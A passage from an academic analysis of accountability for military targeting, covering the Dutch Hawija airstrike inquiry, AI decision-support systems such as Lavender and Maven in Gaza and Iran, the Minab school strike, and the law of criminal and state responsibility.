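The framework's main claim is oddly worded, since it combines a weak "may" with a strong "ensure". Later publications make stronger claims. Verdiesen and colleagues conclude that the Glass Box method allows a process "which ensures accountability", and Verdiesen repeats this in the 2022 abstract. The only new evidence between the original claim and these stronger ones was the simulation of an unarmed drone.

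Verdiesen's thesis acknowledges that there was no time for a structured validation of the framework, the simulation or the feedback process, although academic, military and industry experts commented on the framework as it developed. Verdiesen applied all three only to aerial systems in a tactical setting, and suggests that independent researchers check whether the simulated steps match real missions. Such a check could show that the model is accurate, but not that armed forces that use the framework explain more of their mistakes or explain them better.

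Researchers could test the framework more fairly on past incidents. They could give one group of investigators the framework and another only the usual guidance, then compare how many missing safeguards each group found in the same case. They could also compare countries with and without independent military inspectorates, although such countries differ in many other ways.

The framework would probably have helped investigators sort the causes of the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado. The overly broad classification criteria belong in block 7, the rules of engagement in block 4, and the crew's poor link to headquarters in block 5. But few of these blocks were empty, since the battery had criteria, rules and a crew at the console. A ministry that checked only whether each block was filled would likely have missed the problems with their contents.

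## The Hawija airstrike of 2015 and the account given to parliament

In June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a car-bomb factory in the Iraqi city of Hawija and set off an explosion that killed at least 70 civilians. Pilots flew the aircraft, and although some of the bombs steered themselves by GPS, they steered only to coordinates that people had given them, so no weapon chose its own target. The case is relevant because the government failed to give an accurate account of a strike in which humans made every decision. Ministers gave parliament a false answer three weeks after the strike, and the public did not learn for four years that Dutch aircraft had carried it out.

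The most detailed reconstruction comes from the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), a Dutch commission of inquiry led by Winnie Sorgdrager. The inquiry took four years, and the commission reopened it in 2025 after the defence ministry found a video that it had told the commission no longer existed.

### The target and the damage estimate

The Netherlands was flying for the American-led coalition against Islamic State (ISIS). According to the commission, the coalition located the warehouse complex in December 2014. American intelligence made 13 image scans of it up to April 2015 and saw activity in only three. The CIA confirmed the target from four human sources and noted a risk to "the adjacent residential neighbourhood". In April and May, the coalition also detected homemade explosives at the site about six times, in observations of a few minutes each. The target documents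 did not record the quantity of explosives.

Planners first chose five 500-pound-class bombs. The standard damage calculation put that attack in a high-risk category, and the coalition's limit was zero expected civilian deaths. The planners switched to one 500-pound bomb and five lighter precision bombs, which lowered the risk category to low. The new estimate was one civilian death (a guard) by day and none at night.

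This calculation covered the bombs but not anything they might set off, so its estimate of zero deaths applied only if nothing in the bomb factory exploded. American doctrine left secondary explosions to the commander's judgement. The Intercept (2022) quotes the American chief of targets as writing afterwards that such effects "are impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy". Their exact size may be impossible to estimate, but a factory that fills vehicles with explosives is likely to contain a lot of them.

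The bombs fell just after midnight on 3 June. The summary of an American military investigation, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), lists 136 buildings destroyed and 127 severely damaged. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, puts the total damaged at 400 to 500. The commission uses a figure of "at least 70" civilian deaths, while the Dutch peace organisation PAX reports at least 85 in *Dutch minister of defense travels to Hawija to apologise*. Press reports at the time put the dead at 70 to 150, including ISIS fighters.

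The commission's main conclusion is that the intelligence services missed a large quantity of explosives. It also found that Dutch and American forces should have known that people, including families displaced by the war, lived as well as worked in the industrial zone. In its view, the American commander knowingly took a risk because he considered the factory so dangerous.

### Who could stop the strike

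Several coalition boards and the Iraqi headquarters in Baghdad approved the target. A Dutch officer at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, known as the "red card holder", could veto any mission that broke humanitarian law or Dutch rules.

The two officers who held this role used their power by refusing to take part unless the "night attack" moved from nine in the evening to around midnight. One of them pointed out that people go outside at nine to cool off. The American planner initially resisted because the change also affected a tanker aircraft, but then agreed. The commission considers this careful work. The later time probably protected people who would have been in the street, but not those asleep near an explosion that nobody had calculated.

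The red card holders had little information to base a refusal on. The United States shared its underlying intelligence only with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In October 2014, a Dutch officer in Qatar said he had to trust the damage calculations because he was not allowed to see them. The commander of the Dutch detachment in Jordan told the commission that if the Americans thought a target was good enough, the Netherlands would attack it.

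Better staffing might have helped. The United States had told its partners what expertise to bring, but the Netherlands sent neither an intelligence officer nor a legal adviser to the centre in Qatar. According to an addendum to the commission's report (2026), the Dutch military intelligence service warned the chief of defence about this in the autumn of 2014. The service wanted dozens of extra posts and a few million euros. But the government had already told parliament the maximum number of troops for the mission, and intelligence staff joined the targeting work in Qatar only in May 2016. The commission concludes that the Netherlands, too, knowingly took a risk.

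An intelligence officer could have asked how much explosive the warehouses contained. The answer would have been that nobody knew, which might have been a good enough reason to refuse. The commission found no sign that anyone had estimated the amount before the attack.

The pilots were the people least able to stop the strike. On a planned mission of this kind, they released their bombs at night from kilometres away, could not see whether civilians were near the target, and could not divert a GPS-guided bomb after release. Ministers nevertheless told parliament that the pilots were a final safeguard. In November 2019, the defence minister described "checks and balances" that continued into the cockpit. According to the commission, that was true only of missions in support of troops on the ground, not planned strikes like this one. Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing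 of Hawija* (2025) reports that an earlier minister had also wrongly told MPs that the pilot could have aborted. (The article describes the weapons as "deployed remotely", but both aircraft had pilots on board.)

### What the ministry knew and what it told others

Most of the dates below come from the commission's report, its addendum and its letter to the defence minister of April 2025.

| Date | Event |
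|---|---|
| 3 June 2015 | Within hours, the detachment commander told the ministry that civilians might have died. A Dutch F-16 filmed the damage that morning. |
| 5 June 2015 | The Americans dropped a plan to publicise the strike because reports of civilian deaths were credible. |
| 9 June 2015 | The defence minister, Jeanine Hennis, received a briefing and watched an edited video. |
| 15 June 2015 | The ministry received an initial report from US Central Command that civilian deaths were credible. |
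| 23 June 2015 | Ministers told parliament that they knew of no Dutch involvement in civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq. |
| 29 June 2015 | The after-action report reached the public prosecutor. It mentioned damaged buildings but no civilian casualties. |
| January 2016 | The ministry received a summary of the American investigation, which found civilian deaths probable and the strike lawful. |
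| 18 October 2019 | The newspaper NRC and the broadcaster NOS revealed that Dutch aircraft had carried out the strike. |
| 4 November 2019 | Ank Bijleveld, by then the defence minister, confirmed this and admitted that parliament had received false information in 2015. |

The video Hennis watched lasted two minutes and 17 seconds. Dutch staff had made it for publicity, at American request, and had disguised the fact that the aircraft were Dutch. It included 26 seconds from the morning flight but left out the damage to the surrounding neighbourhoods. The commission thinks it must still have been clear to everyone at the briefing that civilians had almost certainly died. It also thinks Hennis should have informed parliament in confidence.

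Bijleveld at first declined to confirm the Dutch role, citing a coalition agreement to protect pilots. The commission found no such agreement. Each country decided for itself what to disclose, and Canada published its own strikes. The danger to pilots was real, since ISIS had burned a captured Jordanian pilot alive a few months before Hawija. That danger could justify answering parliament in confidence, but it could not justify giving parliament false information.

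Bijleveld then told parliament that the roughly 70 dead included ISIS fighters and that the Americans had not confirmed the number. But since 17 June 2015, an American military database had listed 70 deaths from the strike. In February 2020, the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, wrote that since April 2017 the coalition's published totals had included 70 civilian casualties from Hawija.

### The prosecutor

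The public prosecutor receives an after-action report on every Dutch use of weapons, so most elements of accountability in Bovens's sense were in place. But the explanation given in June 2015 was inadequate, so the prosecutor saw no reason to ask questions. A draft of the report stated that secondary explosions had destroyed "multiple industrial buildings". The detachment commander suspected that civilians had died but left this out because he thought the report should contain only established facts. The commission believes the prosecutor would have opened an investigation immediately if the commander had included his suspicion.

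The defence ministry then appointed three outsiders to examine the commander's conduct, and they cleared him. The minister, Ruben Brekelmans, reported their findings to parliament in a letter, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026). The three had read more than 500 after-action reports from 2014 to 2016. Officers had filled in all of them on the same principle, and only one mentioned suspected civilian casualties.

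This is a good defence of the commander, but it is also a serious criticism of the reports. Officers who record only what someone has observed will seldom record civilian deaths from an air strike, because nobody from the attacking force is on the ground to see them. The commission has the stronger case about the rule itself, because prosecutors had trained every detachment commander before departure and had drawn attention to a European court case after which reports had to include suspicions as well. But until June 2020, the ministry had no written procedure for passing suspicions to the prosecutor. The commander owed an explanation for the omission, and the general practice gave him a reasonable excuse.

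The prosecutor later investigated the attack. *Antwoorden op feitelijke vragen over de Reactie Commissie Sorgdrager F-16 videobeelden Hawija* (2025) lists the evidence the ministry supplied, including the target file, video of the attack and the American investigations. By then, the prosecutor had a much fuller explanation and could question and judge it. The investigation lacked publicity, because it ended before the public knew that the Netherlands had bombed Hawija.

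### Parliament

In April 2015, MPs asked whether Dutch air strikes in Iraq might have caused civilian casualties. This was the right question, and the actor they put it to was obliged to answer. Parliament did not get a truthful explanation, so MPs did not know there was anything to judge and could not pass judgement.

From October 2019, parliament could question ministers properly and threaten real consequences, since a vote of no confidence can bring down a government. But Hennis had left office, so Bijleveld had to answer for her, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, said he had no "active memory" of hearing about the deaths in 2015. A motion of no confidence failed in November 2019. In May 2020, parliament voted unanimously for the inquiry that became the Sorgdrager commission. The matter was still politically unsettled in May 2025, when *Motie over politieke afronding Hawija-dossier en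 bijbehorende verantwoording* (Nordkamp and Van Baarle, 2025) called attention to how often the government had misinformed parliament.

### The commission and the missing video

The commission could see state secrets, question officials who had a duty to cooperate, and publish its judgement. It did not always get a full explanation, and it could not impose consequences. The minister's emails and WhatsApp messages from the period were gone. The military intelligence service refused one request because it thought it had answered enough questions. When the commission asked which of three officers had attended the first meeting about the target, each officer named one of the others.

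The commission had worse access to the Americans, who had blacked out the sources of the four reports that identified the factory. Central Command cancelled a planned visit at the last moment, although its targeting experts spoke to the commission by video link. The people who had chosen the target and calculated the risk did not have to answer to any Dutch forum.

In November 2022, the ministry told the commission that the video from the morning after the strike no longer existed. In March 2025, two months after the report came out, the newspaper de Volkskrant questioned this. Three days later, the minister announced that the video had turned up at Leeuwarden air base.

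A second commission, under Harm Brouwer, investigated the video. According to Brekelmans's letter, it found no sign that anyone had deliberately withheld the recording, and blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and poor organisation. It thought the video had little operational value because American drones had filmed the damage in more detail. Sorgdrager's commission calls the video crucial. Both could be right, because the video would have added little for someone who had the American images, but it was available days earlier, while the detachment commander was still writing his report.

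In response to the commission's findings, the cabinet apologised to parliament in March 2025 for giving it incorrect and incomplete information. The ministry had already agreed in 2020 to tell parliament within a week of opening any internal investigation into suspected civilian casualties.

### Compensation and the civil court

The government maintains that the strike was lawful. In 2020, Bijleveld told parliament that the Netherlands was therefore responsible for the consequences but not liable for them, and she refused to compensate individuals. In van de Poel's terms, the state accepted that others could demand an explanation but not that they could require it to remedy the harm.

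It did voluntarily pay €4.5 million for two projects that repaired shops and the electricity network. Iraqis who spoke to the commission thought this was far too little, and the mayor of Hawija said people in the city were angry that the victims themselves had received nothing. Brekelmans apologised for the unintended consequences of the strike in March 2025, and repeated the apology in Hawija on 15 January 2026, where about 100 residents told him what had happened to them. PAX puts the cost of the further community projects he promised at about €10 million. In February 2026, the ministry was still preparing to request proposals for them. Later that year, during a debate on the addendum in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the MP Piri said that the victims and their relatives still had no redress.

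By late November 2019, 28 survivors and relatives had approached the Dutch lawyer Liesbeth Zegveld to seek compensation from the state. A civil court is the only forum here in which the victims can start proceedings themselves. It can make the state defend its reasons and order it to pay. The case was still running in January 2025, when the Dutch defence ministry (2025) expected the commission's report to play a part in it, and the court does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026. Judgement is therefore the missing element. Even a ruling may leave much unanswered, because the state could win by showing that the strike was lawful in June 2015, whatever ministers said about it later.

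### What an autonomous weapon would have changed

Suppose the coalition had instead sent an autonomous aircraft to find car-bomb factories around Hawija and bomb them at night if it estimated that no civilians would die. The aircraft would probably have left a better record of how it chose the target. The commission could not establish how long analysts had watched the warehouses, or whether they had studied civilian life in the streets around them. A good log would show which images the aircraft used and what it calculated from them.

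The ministry's main problem was that it failed to find and hand over recordings it already had, and a better log would not have solved this. A log would be more useful if the aircraft automatically sent a copy to the prosecutor. Software could also report that a blast had destroyed buildings far outside the target area, without an officer having to decide whether this counted as a fact about civilian deaths. Someone would still have to read the report and act on it.

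The aircraft could have made the same mistake about the explosives. If its damage model had left out secondary explosions, it would have repeated the error at every other bomb factory it found. Designers could prevent this by programming it not to fire when the amount of explosive in a building was unknown, but this would rule out many of the targets that commanders most wanted to destroy.

If an autonomous aircraft had chosen the target, fewer people could have explained the choice. One of the red card holders was able to tell the commission why nine in the evening was a bad time to attack. An aircraft whose software defined night as the hours after sunset might have attacked at nine, and its log would have shown that it had followed the rules. Its commander could have explained the decision to send it, and its designers could have explained the damage model, but perhaps none of them would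 have considered the warehouses in Hawija or the people who lived beside them.

The false answer to parliament did not depend on the type of weapon. Ministers gave it eight days after the Americans had reported that claims of civilian deaths were credible. They could have given the same answer if the aircraft had been autonomous and had kept a perfect log.

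## AI-generated target lists in Gaza and Iran

The coalition located the bomb factory in Hawija about six months before attacking it. Some armed forces now use software that proposes targets much faster and in far greater numbers. Israel has used such software in Gaza, and the United States has used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. A person has to approve each target and the software attacks nothing itself, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The cases are relevant because that person may have very little control over what they approve, and very little to tell a forum afterwards.

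### Why rules on weapons can miss the software

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for a human to approve or reject. Suppose an armed force moves the signal classifier from the radar-hunting munition to a computer at headquarters. The classifier misidentifies the ambulance's transmitter, and the screen shows the symbol for a radar. An officer clicks "approve", and an ordinary guided missile destroys the ambulance. The software error and the deaths are the same as in the earlier example, but this strike did not involve an autonomous weapon.

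The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it would not require a senior review of the headquarters software. It would not require one for the missile either, because the missile would only be striking a target that a person had selected. The UN's draft text is also about weapon systems. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol covers new means and methods of warfare as well as weapons, but states can disagree about whether a program that sorts intelligence is a means or method of warfare. Neither Israel nor the United States is a party to the Protocol.

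Humanitarian law still applies to the attack, but the classifier may not be subject to the rules on design, testing and training that would apply if it were built into a munition.

The legal distinction depends on whether an officer approves each proposal, not on how much the officer knows or how long they take. The software therefore stays outside the rules on autonomous weapons even if the officer approves every proposal by reflex.

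An advantage of decision support is that there is often time to think. The Patriot crew had a minute because they believed a missile was about to hit them, whereas a decision about a name on a target list can usually wait until the next day. If reviewers spend only seconds on each name, that is probably because someone decided they should.

### What +972 Magazine and Local Call reported

The best-known account of such a list is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine (2024) identifies only by initials.

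According to these officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and then looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists some characteristics that such a system could use, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses.

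People with high enough ratings became potential targets. The list peaked at 37,000 names, but its length depended on where the army set the threshold. One officer said that the army attacked people with lower ratings on days when it was short of targets. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list so that the army could strike them at home. Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham, says these strikes happened at night, when the targets were with their families.

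The officers said that the army at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had classified about 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, and had "zero added value as a human" beyond a stamp of approval.

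If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. The true number could be higher, because a lower threshold than the one used for the sample would normally let in more mistakes. The 20-second check would have caught few of them, because it could remove a woman but not a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited a militant's phone. The officers mentioned both kinds of error.

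The army also probably did not have to work this fast. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, or the same five weeks for 30 officers. Ten minutes may still be too little to decide whether to kill someone. Trained analysts were no doubt scarce, but a large army at war could probably have found 30.

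### The Israeli military's account

Israel's military, the IDF (2024), rejects most of this. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Another tool, Habsora ("the gospel"), suggests buildings and other objects that analysts might investigate. The IDF says that neither tool selects targets and that analysts may not rely on either alone.

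The IDF also describes a review procedure in which a trained analyst examines the evidence and identifies the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after hearing from other specialists and weighing the strike's expected military advantage against its expected harm to civilians.

| Question | Officers quoted by Abraham | IDF |
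|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A system that rates how likely people are to be militants | A database that cross-references intelligence |
| Could a name on it be enough? | Yes, in practice, after the first two weeks | No, the rules forbid it |
| How did people check a name? | In about 20 seconds, mainly for sex | By independent examination and a second officer's approval |
| How often was it wrong? | About 10 per cent of the time | No figure given |
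| How many people were on it? | Up to 37,000 | No figure given |

The two sides agree that the tools exist, that Israeli intelligence staff used them in their work on targets, and that people gave the approvals. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce more targets. The unnamed officers are the only source for the numbers. Fortune (2024) reported the day after publication that nobody had verified their accounts, which is easy to forget when commentators repeat the figures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), for example, ran an opinion piece that treated the 20 seconds and the 10 per cent as findings.

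Six insiders' accounts of the same practice are still substantial evidence, and much of the IDF's reply does not contradict them. The reply mostly sets out what IDF procedures require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Analysts could have spent 20 seconds on a target even if a rule required them to examine each one independently.

In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This contradicts the claim that a system rated people from 1 to 100, since such a rating would be exactly that kind of prediction. The IDF could support its denial by letting an independent body see the database. It could also publish how long analysts took over each name and how many they rejected. Without such figures, its description of the procedure is a reason to think the army had good rules, but only weak evidence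 that analysts followed them.

### Maven and the campaign against Iran

The main facts about AI use in the war with Iran come from named American officials. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that advanced AI tools helped his staff sift data and cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop notes that he did not name any system.

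Other sources name the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging items on a screen, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

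Press reports also say that the military used Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic. Defense One (2026) cautions against imagining a chatbot that picks targets by itself, because Claude was one part of the larger Maven system. The same article quotes The Washington Post's report that AI tools helped to gather intelligence, pick targets, plan missions and assess damage. How much of this was Claude's work is not clear from public sources. (The Pentagon had meanwhile labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after a dispute about the terms on which it could use the company's technology.)

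The speed of the campaign is better documented than the software's role in any particular attack. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* considers the scale and pace of the operations to be what is new, since militaries have been building AI into targeting for nearly a decade.

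At a thousand targets a day, a superior who wanted to read every approval would have had 86 seconds for each, working around the clock. This figure does not measure the time spent on each target, because many teams worked in parallel and planning had begun weeks before the war.

Supporters of such systems often expect them to reduce civilian harm by giving analysts better information, but there is little evidence so far that they do. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined American strikes in Somalia when the military was first trying out Maven. It found that civilian harm rose, and it found no sign that the software had reduced it. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed. But it is a reason to ask for data before accepting that faster targeting is also more careful.

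### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168, most of them children, and American senators have cited reports of at least 175.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Twenty-five senators summarised press reports about it in a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) on 13 July. According to these reports, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the database planners took their targets from. Staff reviewed the site several times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. Later reports added that the system contained warnings that the intelligence was old, and that people ignored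 them for the sake of "expediency".

In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and a second city, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. If so, the missile worked, as did the munition that hit the ambulance, and the mistake was in the choice of target. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

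None of these reported findings identifies a role for AI in the strike. The senators' letter describes an outdated database and people who did not correct it or heed its warnings. Semafor's unnamed sources also blame humans rather than AI. This does not prove that AI played no part. If planners worked on the target in Maven, it would matter whether the software showed them the 2019 remark or the warnings about old intelligence, and no official has published an answer. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not seem to have released its investigation.

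Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups the strike with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Crootof argues that the institution is responsible rather than the software. This seems right on the published facts, and would remain largely right if the investigation found that Maven had proposed the school. Somebody had a duty to keep the target database up to date, and somebody decided to connect fast planning software to it, or to keep using it during a fast campaign, without first checking how old its entries were.

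The senators wrote that the Pentagon owes "a clear accounting" to Congress, the American people and the victims' families. Congress is a forum in Bovens's full sense, and the senators asked that it receive the full investigation, a public version and a briefing within a week. But when the UN mission reported two months later, the administration had neither released the findings nor directly accepted responsibility. Associated Press (2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, adds that the military delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. As after Hawija, officials seem to have had the information long before the public did.

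### What the approving officer could control and explain

An officer who reviews a proposed target formally has complete control over the strike, because it cannot go ahead if they refuse. Their ability to use this veto well depends on the information they can see. According to Abraham's sources, reviewers of Lavender targets checked hardly anything except the person's sex, so they would have approved a male schoolteacher with a name similar to a militant's as readily as the militant. Judged by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, this human review added almost nothing.

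In the Minab case, it is still unknown whether reviewers saw a warning that the intelligence was old. Semafor reports that people with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. That would be a good excuse for an individual reviewer, but a much weaker one if the reviewer saw such a warning and clicked past it.

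The officer can later account only for what they knew. If a board of inquiry asked the Lavender reviewer why the army killed a certain man, the officer could truthfully say that the system had marked him and that he was male, but could not say why the system had marked him. Abraham's article describes officers who did not have to look at the underlying data, and even if they did look, they might not be able to understand why a machine-learning system had marked someone. In Verdiesen's terms, this combines a socio-technical accountability gap with a possible technical one.

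A reviewer who followed the IDF's official procedure could give a far better account, naming the sources they had consulted, and the second officer and the commander could explain why they had agreed. The dispute about how the army used Lavender is therefore also about whether anyone could now explain the individual strikes.

It is less clear who, if anyone, oversaw the rate of approvals. The IDF's procedure provides for review by a second officer and a commander, but both look at one target at a time. A commander who receives 50 well-presented targets in a day may not know that the analyst spent only 15 minutes on all of them. The sample of several hundred names provided oversight of the software but not of the reviewers, and the officers say it allowed the army to relax its checks. They also recalled superiors shouting at them to produce more targets. If their account is accurate, the people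 best placed to slow the approvals were pressuring them to work faster.

Oversight of this kind would not be technically difficult. The software could record how long each reviewer looked at a target, which documents they opened and how often they refused. If about one name in ten is wrong and a reviewer refuses one in 500, the review is not working. An inspector could also add names known to be wrong to the queue, as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. This would directly measure automation bias in the reviewers themselves.

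The United States has an office that might set such requirements, but it is very small. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on an audit of the office by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. In 2022 the Pentagon gave the office the task of overseeing the responsible use of AI, and by February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten posts. Three people cannot do much to check how a department of that size uses AI, though even a full staff could not have supervised every planner in the Iran campaign.

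### Whether approval preserves responsibility

Armed forces that use these systems usually respond to concerns about accountability by pointing to the human who approves the targets. This argument has some force. With a decision-support system, unlike with Sparrow's aircraft, a moral agent decides, knowing that people may die and being able to refuse. An officer who approves a target on thin evidence has made a choice that a board can properly question. The officer also cannot plead ignorance as easily as the Patriot crew could. An officer who knew that one name in ten was wrong, and who checked only the target's sex, knew that some approvals would be mistaken.

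*Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* (Goodfriend, 2024) argues more broadly for keeping attention on people, including senior commanders and technology companies. Attributing the results to an algorithm would excuse the people who, on Abraham's account, set the threshold for the list, accepted an error rate of 10 per cent and decided how many civilians the army could kill along with each target.

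The opposing argument is that human approval mainly provides someone to blame. A junior officer who has 20 seconds to decide, can't see the evidence and has a superior demanding more targets is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. The officer approves the target, but other people chose the software, the threshold and the pace. If a strike goes wrong, the institution can say that a human made the decision, as its policy required.

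How much blame the approving officer deserves depends mostly on whether the officer could have refused, or taken longer, without being punished. An officer who was free to spend an hour on a name and spent 20 seconds deserves a good share of the blame for a mistake. If the army set the pace, most of the blame belongs to whoever set it, although the officer should still have to explain going along with it. Abraham's sources describe something closer to the second situation. A commander who authorises 20-second checks on a list known to be 10 per cent wrong can foresee mistakes, so there is no responsibility gap. An inquiry that questioned only the approving officer would therefore miss the person most responsible.

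An armed force could make human approval a more meaningful check by requiring each reviewer to record, before the strike, which evidence they relied on and why it was sufficient. A forum examining the strike later would then have reasons written beforehand, and the commander could quickly see whether they were all the same. The requirement would also slow the process, since few people could read the evidence and write such a note in 20 seconds.

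## Courts, state responsibility and the proposal for war torts

A reviewer's note of the reasons for a strike would help a board of inquiry work out what happened. It could also be evidence in court, but courts decide narrower questions. A criminal court decides whether a particular person committed a crime, and a civil or international court decides whether someone owes the victims a remedy.

### Criminal courts and the state of mind

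A war crime consists of a forbidden act, such as an attack on civilians, and a guilty state of mind. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that the accused must have acted "willfully", which courts usually take to mean intentionally or recklessly. A reckless person knows that the harm may happen and accepts the risk. Negligence, which means taking too little care over a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen, is normally not enough for a war crime.

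The International Criminal Court may require more than recklessness. Under Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, the accused must normally have meant to cause the result or been "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". If a commander knows that a munition attacks one in every hundred civilian transmitters it encounters, the commander knows that a launch may kill an ambulance crew, but not that it will. If 500 such munitions each encountered one civilian transmitter, the chance of at least one wrongful strike would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that whoever ordered all 500 launches knew a wrongful strike would occur, although judges might insist on considering each launch separately.

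Boutin mentions another reading of the law, based on the First Additional Protocol and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. On this reading, it is enough that an operator foresaw and accepted the risk of attacking civilians. The same launch could therefore be a crime before one court and not before another.

A war crimes conviction for the ambulance strike is unlikely. The operator's video had frozen. The designer was careless in never testing the software on civilian transmitters, but did not knowingly accept the risk of killing an ambulance crew. A commander who knew that ambulances used the road, but believed that the munition attacked only radars, was negligent at most. If the commander had also read a test report that described the confusion, a prosecutor could argue that the launch was reckless. The charge would concern the commander's own decision, so the munition's autonomy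 would be no defence.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) warns that operators and programmers would blame each other, which could make it hard to prove whose instructions led to an attack. Crootof replies that courts deal with such questions of fact all the time. This seems right if the records survive.

National courts can sometimes punish conduct that international courts would not. Crootof notes that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently, and that American military law punishes some deaths caused by culpable negligence. A Dutch commander who never asked about ambulances might therefore face a charge at home that the International Criminal Court would not bring.

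Some lawyers want criminal liability to cover more kinds of negligence. Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility", which would make the officials who buy a weapon criminally liable for foreseeable failures in its review. The legal reviewer in the ambulance case could then be liable. Crootof objects that lethal accidents are so common in war that a general negligence standard would make every commander a war criminal, and prosecutors would then choose their cases for political reasons or bring none at all. The objection is convincing for ordinary carelessness but weaker for gross negligence, because international tribunals already apply something close to that standard to commanders who fail to restrain their troops.

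### The weapon as a subordinate

The doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes they did not order. A prosecutor must show that the superior had effective control over a subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the subordinate's crime, and failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Since commanders send autonomous weapons on missions much as they send soldiers, some lawyers have asked whether the doctrine could cover the weapons too.

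The first obstacle is that command responsibility requires a crime by the subordinate. Human Rights Watch points out that a machine can commit the same act as a war criminal but cannot have the state of mind that makes the act a crime. If the machine has committed no crime, the commander cannot be held responsible for failing to prevent one.

Effective control is also doubtful, because it means a real ability to prevent and punish, not just formal authority. The commander could have prevented the strike by not launching, but could not intervene afterwards if the munition lacked a radio link, and a munition cannot be punished.

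On the requirement of knowledge, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a superior has "reason to know" only after receiving information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put commanders on notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. The second answer seems better, because identical munitions are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas one soldier's crime is little evidence about the rest of the platoon. If a commander had heard that one of these munitions had destroyed a van with a civilian transmitter a week earlier, that should have been alarming enough to justify further inquiry.

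In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dickinson (2018) reports that the legal scholar Jens David Ohlin thinks commanders can still be held criminally responsible. Ohlin compares an autonomous weapon to a bureaucracy. Officials who direct a murderous bureaucracy can be guilty because they control it, even though others make some of the decisions. Dickinson doubts that commanders have comparable control over a complex weapon, and notes that Ohlin would still require recklessness. The comparison also fits a regime that set out to kill civilians better than a unit that was hunting radars.

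Boutin describes two further arguments, that superiors might be liable for failing to place proper limits on a weapon's use, or for knowingly deploying an unpredictable weapon where doing so was reckless. Both arguments concern what the commander did, so they fit direct responsibility better, and a court that followed them would not have to treat the munition as a soldier.

Command responsibility would still apply between the humans. If the commander launched the munition recklessly, a superior who knew about the test report and did nothing could also be liable. But if the commander was only negligent, under the usual rules there is no war crime for which the superior could be liable, and the doctrine does not apply to the ambulance case.

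### What the state owes

A state can be responsible under international law even if no individual is guilty. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state commits an internationally wrongful act if its conduct breaches an international obligation. A court first decides whether the conduct counts as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution, and then whether it breached an obligation. Neither step generally requires anyone to have had a guilty mind.

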